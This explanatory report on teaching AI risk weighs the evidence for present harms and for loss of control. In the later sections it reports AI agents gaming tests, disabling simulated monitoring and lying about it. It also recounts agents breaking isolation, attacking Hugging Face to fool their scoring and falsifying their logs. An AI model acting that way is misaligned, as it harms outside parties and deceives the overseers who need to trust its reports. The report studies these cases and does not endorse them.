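The most practical objection is that people in the two fields sometimes want opposite policies, which a course about the fields' common causes can hide. Open-weight models are the clearest case. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and change the model. People worried about concentration of power often welcome this because it makes users less dependent on a few companies and lets researchers with little money study the model. People worried about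 misuse point out that criminals can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall a model once it is public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this disagreement about central control in papers from both fields.

Safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing a language model's toxic output made it more biased against marginalised groups. A pupil who has learned only that hate speech and bomb instructions have the same cause might expect one filter to solve both problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour building connections between the fields, but admit that doing so could sometimes "dilute meaningful AI governance" and that confrontation may be useful.

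A joint course can deal with this objection by teaching where ethics and safety conflict. Open-weight models would be a good debate topic, because both sides want to prevent harm and pupils cannot win just by showing more concern. But the teacher has to plan for the debate, since a lesson plan based only on the idea that ethics and safety belong together will leave it out.

Some people in AI ethics have a deeper worry, that a course about preventing harm would leave out much of what makes their subject distinctive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that much ethical work on AI has other purposes, such as working out who has the right to make a decision, whether people can accept that person's authority, and what is owed to those a system has wronged. If an algorithm rejects a student's university application, for example, she may deserve an explanation and an appeal even if neither prevents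 future mistakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can leave such questions outside AI safety because other researchers will study them. But if a school's only AI course leaves them out, no other lesson will cover them.

People on the safety side object that a joint course makes extinction sound like a larger version of the harm done by a bad video feed. Those who fear superintelligence think extinction differs in kind, because people might get no second chance to correct their mistake. The accumulative argument, that present harms might add up to a collapse, can make this problem worse. A teacher could spend ten hours on bias and disinformation, mention that argument in the last five minutes, and sincerely believe that the class had covered existential risk. The pupils would still not know why anyone thinks an AI system might resist being switched off.

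## The case for teaching the dispute as an open question

Supporters of teaching the dispute as an open question want teachers to present the competing arguments and let pupils decide. If a class debates whether AI could cause human extinction, for example, half the pupils have to explain why a system might resist being switched off, so everyone at least hears the argument. This approach suits a teacher who cannot tell whether extinction risk is too speculative to teach or more important than anything else on the timetable.

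Teachers can't treat every question about AI as open. A teacher who asked pupils to decide whether Amazon's recruiting tool marked down women's CVs would be hiding a fact from them. Teachers therefore need a rule for deciding which questions to leave open, and philosophers of education have argued about what that rule should be since at least 1981.

### Three criteria for a controversial question

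Teaching is directive if the teacher intends to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive if the teacher intends to leave that judgement to them. In *Reading Task*, a study guide to an article by the philosopher Michael Hand, Aldridge (2026) warns students not to confuse this distinction with the choice between lectures and discussions. A discussion is still directive if the teacher steers it towards an answer.

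Hand compares three criteria for what to teach non-directively:

- Behavioural: people in fact disagree about the question.
- Political: the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, do not settle it.
- Epistemic: contrary views on it are both reasonable.

Hand objects that the behavioural criterion admits too many questions. Some people believe the Earth is flat, but no geography teacher should leave pupils to decide whether it is. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, describe an earlier objection by Robert Dearden, who feared that pupils would come to think truth is whatever some group believes. The criterion can also exclude questions that have no settled answer, because, as Hand points out, some are too remote from most people's concerns to cause much argument. The danger from superintelligence was arguably one of these twenty years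 ago.

Hand argues that the political criterion confuses teaching with law. Public values limit what a state may force people to do, whereas a teacher gives reasons and advice. A government should not force anyone to exercise, but a school can still recommend it. Public values also change, as Anders and Shudak show with the example of divorce. It was seen first as clearly wrong, then as controversial, and later as acceptable, so teachers following this criterion would have had to change their approach twice.

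Hand defends the epistemic criterion, which he takes from Dearden. He argues that education should make pupils rational, so teachers should encourage them to accept a claim only if the evidence is good enough. If teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils may conclude that agreement matters more than evidence. In *Revisited* (2025), he surveyed the objections to his argument since 2008 and defended it again.

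Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects that argument but keeps part of the criterion. When a maths teacher withholds an answer, pupils assume that they are meant to work it out, not that there isn't one. Tillson applies the criterion to what he calls momentous propositions, where failing to believe the truth could be very harmful. His example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. Doctors who knew this and told nobody would be doing wrong. Teachers should teach a momentous proposition as true when experts agree on it, and should not pretend that experts agree when they don't.

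Extinction from AI would be about as momentous as anything could be. That is a reason to teach the claim that it could happen, though not evidence that the claim is true. Hand argues that schools should examine religious claims because some have enough support to deserve serious consideration, they make a practical difference to people's lives, and judging them takes particular skills. The same argument applies to the claim about extinction, provided that it too has enough support to deserve serious consideration. This is a better reason to include the topic than the expected-value calculation, since it doesn't depend on whether the probability is 1% or 2%.

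### Questions that open and close

The education researcher Diana Hess, who with Paula McAvoy studied how 21 American high-school teachers handled controversial topics, adds two distinctions in an interview with Kappan, an American education magazine. She separates empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions about what people should do, and settled questions from open ones. Whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question. Hess calls it "inauthentic and problematic" to teach a settled question as open, and she objects just as much to teaching an open policy question as if it had a definitive answer.

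Some questions are moving between open and settled. In *The Political Classroom*, Hess and McAvoy call such questions "in the tip" (quoted in Jordan's 2021 notes on the book). When the book came out in 2015, the question of whether same-sex marriage should be legal was moving from open to settled in the United States.

Questions about AI can be settled much faster. In 2025 a class could have debated whether AI agents would ever attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 largely settled whether this can happen. Settled questions can also reopen. DebateUS's *Teaching AI* (2026), a curriculum map for American high-school teachers, attaches an "expiry note" to the familiar claim that AI just predicts the next word. Teachers who reuse last year's lesson should check which of its questions have since been settled or reopened.

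### Six statements about AI

The table applies the behavioural and epistemic criteria to six statements that a class might discuss.

| Statement | Do people disagree? | Are both views reasonable? | How to teach it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition has erred more for some groups | Mostly about how far it still does | No | Directively | Researchers have measured the difference |
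| People have used deepfakes in elections | Mostly about the effect | No | Directively | Voters in New Hampshire received a fake Biden call in 2024 |
| AI agents have acted outside their authorised scope | Mostly about what it means | No | Directively | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test |
| AGI will arrive by 2030 | Yes | Yes | Non-directively | Forecasts differ, and so do definitions of AGI |
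| Advanced AI could cause extinction | Yes | Yes | Non-directively | Informed researchers disagree, and no past case can settle it |
| Extinction risk should take priority over bias | Yes | Yes | Non-directively | The answer depends on uncertain probabilities and disputed values |

The political criterion is useful only for the last statement, because the others are about facts. Equality and the protection of life are both public values, but a government cannot use either value to decide which of the two problems to work on first. The statement is therefore controversial on all three criteria. Pupils should also ask whether "priority" means research money or lesson time.

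Small changes in wording would move several statements to a different row. For example, a teacher should not teach "Deepfakes have decided elections" as fact. "Could cause extinction" is ambiguous. If it only means that extinction is not impossible, hardly anyone would deny it. The reasonable disagreement is about whether the chance is high enough to plan for.

Some people would deny that extinction from AI is an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares would treat it as settled, while some of their critics consider the idea a fantasy. The best evidence that the question is open comes from people who take a side without dismissing the other, such as Narayanan, who expects people to stay in control of AI but still takes existential threats seriously.

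The statement about 2030 is unusual because it has a deadline, and a fourteen-year-old today will be about eighteen by then. Pupils could write down a definition of AGI and a probability, seal them in an envelope and check them when they leave school. Giving a probability also means they don't have to answer yes or no. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, recommends that schools encourage as much confidence in a claim as the evidence supports, which for a forecast usually means a level between certainty and disbelief.

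### Lessons that leave the verdict to students

Michaelsen's *Lesson Plan* (2025) covers a single topic, whether AI could escape human control. Pupils annotate a Guardian article in which experts urge AI companies to calculate the chance of this, as scientists calculated the chance that the first nuclear test would set the atmosphere on fire. They mark the historical analogies and the ways the article creates urgency. Then they discuss whether anyone can put a meaningful number on such a risk, and write an essay with at least one counterargument.

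The questions are open, but the reading list leans toward concern about extinction. The main article is a warning, and two of the three supplementary readings cover the same call for risk calculations or the work of Tegmark, who is worried about extinction. One essay question is whether the fear of losing control is justified or a barrier to innovation. Pupils could answer it well without learning that some researchers consider extinction a distraction from present harms. Michaelsen does ask them to look for bias and omissions in what they read, so an alert pupil might notice the gap. Adding DAIR's reply to the pause letter would fill it more reliably.

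In their open textbook chapter in *AI for Teachers*, de la Higuera and Iyer (2024) offer preparation for teachers rather than a lesson. They expect older pupils to ask about AI's risks to civilisation. They reassure teachers that nobody has to give definite answers, but think it fair for teachers to understand "the contours of the controversy", and ask, as a comparison, whether a physics teacher should know about Hiroshima. They describe three positions: the concerns of the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement that followed it, and the view that talk of extinction hides more urgent problems.

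Their ending is weaker. They conclude that "both positions are probably sound", but by then they have dropped the view that there are more urgent problems and are comparing enthusiasts with people who want regulation. "Sound" is also the wrong word, because two contrary views can both be reasonable, which is all the epistemic criterion requires, but they cannot both be true. A pupil told that both sides are right has no reason to weigh the arguments.

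DebateUS's map, updated in August 2026, combines directive and non-directive teaching across thirteen modules. The early modules mostly explain how AI works. The module on agents explains that an agent with 95% reliability at each step is almost certain to fail somewhere in a task of 200 steps. Pupils can check this with a calculator. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 200 is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than 1 in 28,000. The arithmetic is not open to debate, but pupils could argue about whether the high chance of failure makes agents more or less dangerous.

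Later modules cover questions on which DebateUS says students "should be arguing rather than absorbing". In module 11, students use two packets of evidence to debate whether language alone can represent the world, and they complete a take-home task instead of a test. The AGI module presents four definitions, four types of forecaster and five questions to ask about any forecast. It deliberately omits specific forecasts, so it should stay current longer than a lesson built around this year's predictions. The module on superintelligence covers the range of serious positions and includes a note on student anxiety.

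This order makes sense, because pupils learn how AI systems work before they argue about where the technology is going. However, the study of training data covers only one present harm, bias, and no module is mainly about surveillance or disinformation. Pupils would be well prepared to debate when AGI might arrive, but much less prepared to debate whether extinction should take priority over bias.

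Harvard's CS 2881R is a graduate course on AI safety for students who can already train a neural network. Three of them, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, wrote up the first week, in September 2025. The reading contrasted "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that change will be gradual, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve their own successors and become superhuman within about five years, while the United States and China race. The class also read a study that gave both sides some data to argue about, in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long a task such systems can complete.

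Some students objected that the scenario was too specific, and others that society adopts new technology more slowly than the scenario describes. Wang replied to the second group that the danger in *AI 2027* comes mainly from competition and from AI used in narrow domains, perhaps only inside laboratories, so it doesn't depend on public adoption. The exchange is a good example of what the approach can achieve, because the students used the main argument of one reading to test the other and found where the two actually disagree.

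Boaz Barak, the lecturer for *CS 2881R*, told the class that he would try not to be too opinionated about which risks matter most. The course page (Barak, 2025) also discloses that he works at OpenAI and invites students who see a problem with this to contact him or the university. Later weeks cover surveillance, military uses and emotional reliance on AI. But the first week's opposed readings are both about how far and how fast AI will develop, and neither is mainly about what society owes to the people AI is harming now.

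### The duty of balance in England

English schools have a legal duty, as well as an educational reason, to be careful in teaching this dispute. Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues, including in extracurricular activities. These sections apply to maintained schools, which local authorities fund, but academies and independent schools have equivalent duties.

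A father and school governor tested the law in 2007, after the government sent Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to every state secondary school. New Law Journal's *EDUCATION—SCHOOL—POLITICAL VIEWS* (2007) reports that the judge found nine factual errors in the film but let schools show it if a guidance note came with it. He held that teachers may use one-sided material if they put it in context through teaching and debate. He took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, which did not require equal air time. A teacher could presumably show a documentary about extinction from AI on the same terms.

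The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains that campaign groups, lobbyists and charities can hold partisan political views. A view is political if, for example, people express it to change the law or government policy. PauseAI's call for an international treaty fits this description, and so does a campaign to ban police from using face recognition. The evidence of present harm may be much stronger for face recognition, but a ban is still a political remedy. The guidance takes the same approach to climate change, where teachers can present the science as fact but should be balanced about the solutions.

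A school can still invite a campaigner. The Department for Education allows visits from election candidates and party representatives if teachers make sure pupils get a balanced account. The same reasoning should cover a speaker from PauseAI. The teacher could explain beforehand what the group wants and who disagrees. Pupils should also hear a significantly different view, though it need not come from a second speaker or on the same day. Hearing one speaker who wants a six-month pause and another who wants a permanent ban would not be enough, because both want AI companies to stop.

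A speaker should not present the risk of extinction as undisputed fact, and the teacher should not encourage pupils to sign a petition afterwards. Schools would be wise to take the same care with a speaker from an AI company who argues against regulation. For pupils too young to tell contested views from facts, the Department suggests that teachers consider whether a topic is suitable at all, or focus on factual content.

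### Objections and replies

Both camps could complain of false balance. Researchers on present harms may feel that a debate gives speculation the same standing as documented injustice. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that it makes an urgent warning look like a matter of taste. To partly address these complaints, teachers should not put the documented harms up for debate. An open question also need not have two equally likely answers, so a pupil can reasonably finish the lesson thinking extinction very improbable.

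A debate that gives two teams five minutes each makes the evidence look evenly divided, though, whatever the teacher has said about it. Asking pupils for probabilities instead of votes would help. Hess stopped asking for a show of hands at the start of a discussion, because people find it hard to change their minds after taking a public position.

Tillson raises the related problem that merely asking a question can create doubt. A lesson on whether vaccines cause autism suggests to pupils that they might. Similarly, nine-year-olds who had never worried about AI might start to if their teacher asked whether it will kill everyone. With children that young, the teacher could reasonably wait until someone brings it up.

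Teachers may also lack the expertise to judge the argument. Tillson thinks nobody can expect them to be experts on everything, and that classroom debates can mislead pupils about what they are able to judge. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, he says, it is probably because the theory is too hard for the class. His solution is to defer to expert consensus. There is no such consensus on extinction from AI, and people don't even agree on who the experts are. Anders and Shudak would call a question controversial when the authorities in the relevant fields cannot agree, but safety researchers and ethics researchers would disagree about which fields are relevant.

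A teacher can run a useful debate without knowing who is right. It takes much less expertise to notice that a pupil has not defined AGI, has confused "could" with "will", or has attacked an argument that nobody made than to settle the dispute. Preparation matters more than expertise. Hess says that spontaneous discussions are almost always poor because too few students know enough to take part, so teachers should hand out the reading in advance. They can also choose a narrower question. A class of fifteen-year-olds could make progress on whether AI companies should have to publish their safety tests, but would struggle to judge whether engineers can give a superintelligence the right aims.

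A harder objection to answer is that choosing the question already takes a side. Hess asks whether just saying that climate change is open for debate is a biased political act, according to *Controversy in the Classroom*, Argument-Centered Education's review of one of her earlier books. With AI, the question "Will AI wipe us out?" makes extinction the main issue even if every pupil answers no. "Which matters more, bias or extinction?" implies that the two compete, which supporters of a joint course deny. A debate about who should pay for a wrongful arrest leaves extinction out.

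In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory (2014) suggests letting pupils examine the framing dispute for themselves. A teacher could write the three questions above on the board and ask who would prefer each one and what it leaves out. The class could then choose a question or write a better one. The teacher would still influence the result by picking the three, but pupils would practise noticing that kind of influence. Teachers who leave extinction out have also taken a side, usually without telling their pupils.

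Teachers can reveal their opinions in small ways, such as nodding at one pupil's answer and raising an eyebrow at another's. The notes from Harvard list possible AI failures in rough order from "classic" to "sci-fi" and state that "sci-fi" is not meant as an insult, but students could easily take the label as a hint about which risks to believe in.

Teachers of older students may do better to say what they think. Hess found no connection between whether teachers shared their views and how good the discussions were, and no sign that students adopted those views. Students did dislike teachers who pressed an opinion on them. But the students were 17 and 18, and Hess suspects that younger ones would react differently. Some evidence also suggested that students from poorer families took less part when teachers shared their views. A teacher who wants to tell a sixth-form class how likely they think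 extinction is should probably wait until the pupils have finished debating it.

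## How strong the evidence is for each harm and scenario

A teacher who tells a sixth-form class how likely extinction is, or that deepfakes threaten elections, should be able to explain what the claim is based on. Both claims go beyond what anyone has observed, so it helps to separate observation from inference and then ask what informed people still dispute.

The evidence for present harms is strong because they have already happened. But people can still overstate how large a real harm is, and this matters most for disinformation.

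### Surveillance and biased decisions

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. By the force's own count, the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Officers made 962 arrests.

These figures are good evidence of large-scale surveillance, since the cameras scanned roughly 1,500 faces for every alert. They do not support the common complaint that face recognition usually picks out the wrong person. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups. Critics also infer that cameras make people less willing to protest, but the police figures cannot show whether that is true. Whether 962 arrests justify scanning so many people depends on values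 as much as evidence.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a different system, which police use to search stored custody photographs. It counted how often a search for someone who was not in the collection still produced a match. Results made public in December 2025 showed that this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The laboratory found these rates at a setting that returns more possible matches, and a stricter setting greatly reduced the gap.

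An officer is supposed to check a match before making an arrest, so a false match does not always lead to a wrongful arrest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is different from police work, but the result gives reason to doubt that human checks remove all the errors.

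That publication contains little else about bias. This year's edition has a narrower focus on risks from the most capable systems and leaves bias, privacy and environmental damage to others. This does not mean that those problems have become less serious.

### Disinformation and persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that AI can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

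The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuader | Effect of the human (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

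The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each reply. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, so it seems to win mainly by supplying more information. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

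These effects are large, and they show that chatbots can persuade people. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention and may also face competing messages from the other side. The experiments also covered persuasion in general, not just disinformation, and persuasion includes an AI system using accurate facts to change someone's mind about housing policy.

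Outside the laboratory, the measured effects are much smaller than warnings about elections suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only about 1% of the content that social media users or companies flag as misleading is AI-generated. Detection probably misses some AI-generated content, but the share would have to be many times higher for AI to be the main source of misleading content. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns run with their products found little sign that people had shared the material widely.

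Evidence conflicts on the common fear that AI will sway voters by tailoring propaganda to each one's personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts one team's finding that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive with an earlier study by Hackenburg that found only small effects. Where tailoring helps, the gain seems to be around three points.

### Misuse for fraud, hacking and biological weapons

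Fraud is the most familiar kind of misuse. In one study, listeners mistook an AI-made copy of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody knows how much money criminals have stolen this way, partly because some victims are too embarrassed to report the theft.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

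AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

The networks were small and nobody was defending them, and the attacker started with access to the network. A real bank would be harder to attack. AISI's figures for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. But AISI limited how much text the models could process when it measured task length, which understates what they can do. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in real attacks. People still dispute whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, since a model that finds a weakness in a system can also help the system's owner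 fix it.

The fear about biology is that an AI system could coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this kind of coaching in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), using a virus not known to cause disease. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. About half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

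The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants with AI and those without it both named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

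The trial does not rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More of the AI group managed to grow cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and its members generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

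The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide a huge advantage, but a modest one is still quite possible. It provides little evidence about the more capable models that followed, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy the materials, which the trial provided. Even a successful attack would be very far from extinction, which would require a disease to reach nearly everyone despite every attempt to contain it.

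### The argument for loss of control, step by step

The argument is that current trends could lead to an AI system permanently escaping human control. Hardly anyone claims that this has already happened. The table lists the steps of this argument separately because people who accept the early ones often disagree about the later ones.

| Step | What people have observed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies build agents that work for long periods with little supervision | Models complete longer tasks every few months, though agents still lose track of long ones | Observed |
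| 2. Some agents pursue something other than what people intended | Agents have exploited loopholes in tests instead of doing the task | Observed |
| 3. An agent hides this or evades supervision | Models have disabled simulated monitoring and then given false accounts of it | Observed, mostly in experiments |
| 4. An agent becomes able to defeat attempts to stop it | Models can do parts of what this would take, such as hacking and copying files | Partly observed |
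| 5. People everywhere fail to regain control | Nothing | Inferred |
| 6. The system kills everyone or permanently takes away people's power to decide | Nothing | Inferred |

The last three steps depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on this idea. It is plausible, but it assumes that future systems will pursue goals consistently enough for it to apply, and it doesn't show that they would overcome human efforts to stop them.

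Experts who reject the conclusion usually do so at step 4 or 5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concludes that current systems could not cause a loss of control because they fail at long tasks and cannot reliably pass, for example, the identity checks needed to rent computers, but its evidence ends in December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, reaches the same conclusion but cites the earlier report for it, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

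Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the quality of the experiments in 19 studies of eight properties that might make a system dangerous, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They asked whether each study measured the property, covered all of it, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers scored each study independently, and the majority decided the grade.

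The overall grade was "weakly plausible", meaning there is some evidence but it has serious flaws. The grade is not a probability. Six of the eight properties received it. Self-copying received a grade of "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. No study scored well on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory.

The remaining property was situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Uuk and colleagues graded it "weakly implausible", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly recognise when someone is testing them. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a good test. A model can answer questions about itself from memory, so correct answers are weak evidence of situational awareness. OpenAI's o3 wrote during some tests that the task might be a test, which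 is stronger evidence. Uuk and colleagues admit that this grade depends on the scoring method more than any other.

Three of the six researchers, including Uuk and Koivula, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so a critic of the institute would expect a higher grade than this modest one. The researchers also point out that striking results attract attention and were more likely to enter their sample. The evidence may never become very good, because the most convincing experiment would be to let a dangerous system try to escape in the real world, which no responsible researcher would do.

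### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI came closer to that experiment by accident. It was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards reduced, and started tens of thousands of them on a set of security tasks. OpenAI didn't know that some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of these agents, about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

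OpenAI let two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents already had a way to produce the answers they were supposed to submit. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, so they set out to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check into use, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

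The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

Early accounts made the agents sound more innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, which had access to more of the agents' reasoning, found that some recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Carreira could still be right that they meant no damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned" with the assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led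 to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue a score at the expense of what people want, and can harm outsiders while doing so. It is also evidence that agents will sometimes try to hide this from the people supervising them. The main weakness of earlier studies was that researchers had invented scenarios to provoke these behaviours, which was not the case here. Impossible tasks and reduced safeguards are not normal conditions, but companies do make mistakes like these, and the victim was a real company.

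The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power or survive. Their activity declined after many of their runs ended, which suggests they had not found a way to keep going. Nobody tested whether they would have resisted a determined attempt to stop them. To cause extinction, an agent would need a lasting aim, far greater abilities than these agents had, and a way to survive everything governments and companies did in response.

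METR's account has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse much of it. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions unless the text notes it. One investigator, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Calling it a major warning shot is reasonable, but the incident cannot confirm the prediction that it may be the last.

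### Concentration of power

A perfectly obedient AI system could still be dangerous, because it could help a small group take and keep power.

Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a document and engineers can resign. If AI systems did these jobs, a leader would need fewer people's consent. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. A head of state or a company could build AI systems loyal only to one person, hide such loyalties in systems that others rely on, or keep the most powerful systems from everyone else.

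There is evidence for parts of this. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. One company's chatbot had 700 million weekly users by late 2025. Governments have also used AI to hold on to power. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more face recognition after unrest, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political contests could come to depend on who has access to the most persuasive AI.

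None of these studies shows that AI has let anyone take power permanently. A large market share is not political control, and the leading AI companies compete with each other and with developers in other countries. Models that anyone can download also make a monopoly harder to keep. The main unknown is whether AI will become good enough to replace the people who can now refuse an order. If it does, the danger would not depend on the disputed claim that AI systems will seek power for themselves.

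### What forecasts of AGI and extinction measure

Teachers who look for a number will find several, but the people who produced them asked different questions.

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | What does the evidence show about the likelihood of loss of control? | No figure; expert opinion "varies greatly" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% for the median expert; if it happens, 2050 |
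| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding definition of AGI. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, gave a median year of 2047 for AGI. A model could match one well-educated adult, the standard Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, without meeting this definition.

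The panel's figures give an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that falling before 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is an easy mistake to make when reporting this result, and it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The calculation is rough, because it combines the medians of separate answers, but a class could do it in five minutes.

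The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier account of its panel after critics found a similar confusion between predicting an event and predicting other people's opinions.

Experts may also be underestimating the speed of progress. The panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. This does not show that AGI will come before 2050, since software tasks are only a small part of the definition, but it is a reason not to find the panel's dates very reassuring.

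The panel was not asked for a probability of extinction. AI Impacts, a research group, did ask for one when it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, and 10% when it was only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. These medians can't both be accurate, because the second question covers only some of the catastrophes covered by the first. Different people answered the two versions, but the wording probably explains much of the difference.

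The answers about timing were just as sensitive to wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take extinction seriously but very poor evidence that the probability is 5%, so a teacher should not put that figure into an expected-value calculation as though it were a measurement.

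### Grading the harms and scenarios

The grades below measure how strong the evidence is, not how likely or severe each outcome is. A catastrophe may still deserve more attention than a well-documented minor harm, even if the evidence for it is weak.

- Strong: people have measured the harm in real use.
- Moderate: the harm has happened, but its scale or AI's contribution is unclear.
- Weak: people have observed some of the steps and infer the rest.
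- Speculative: the case depends almost entirely on argument.

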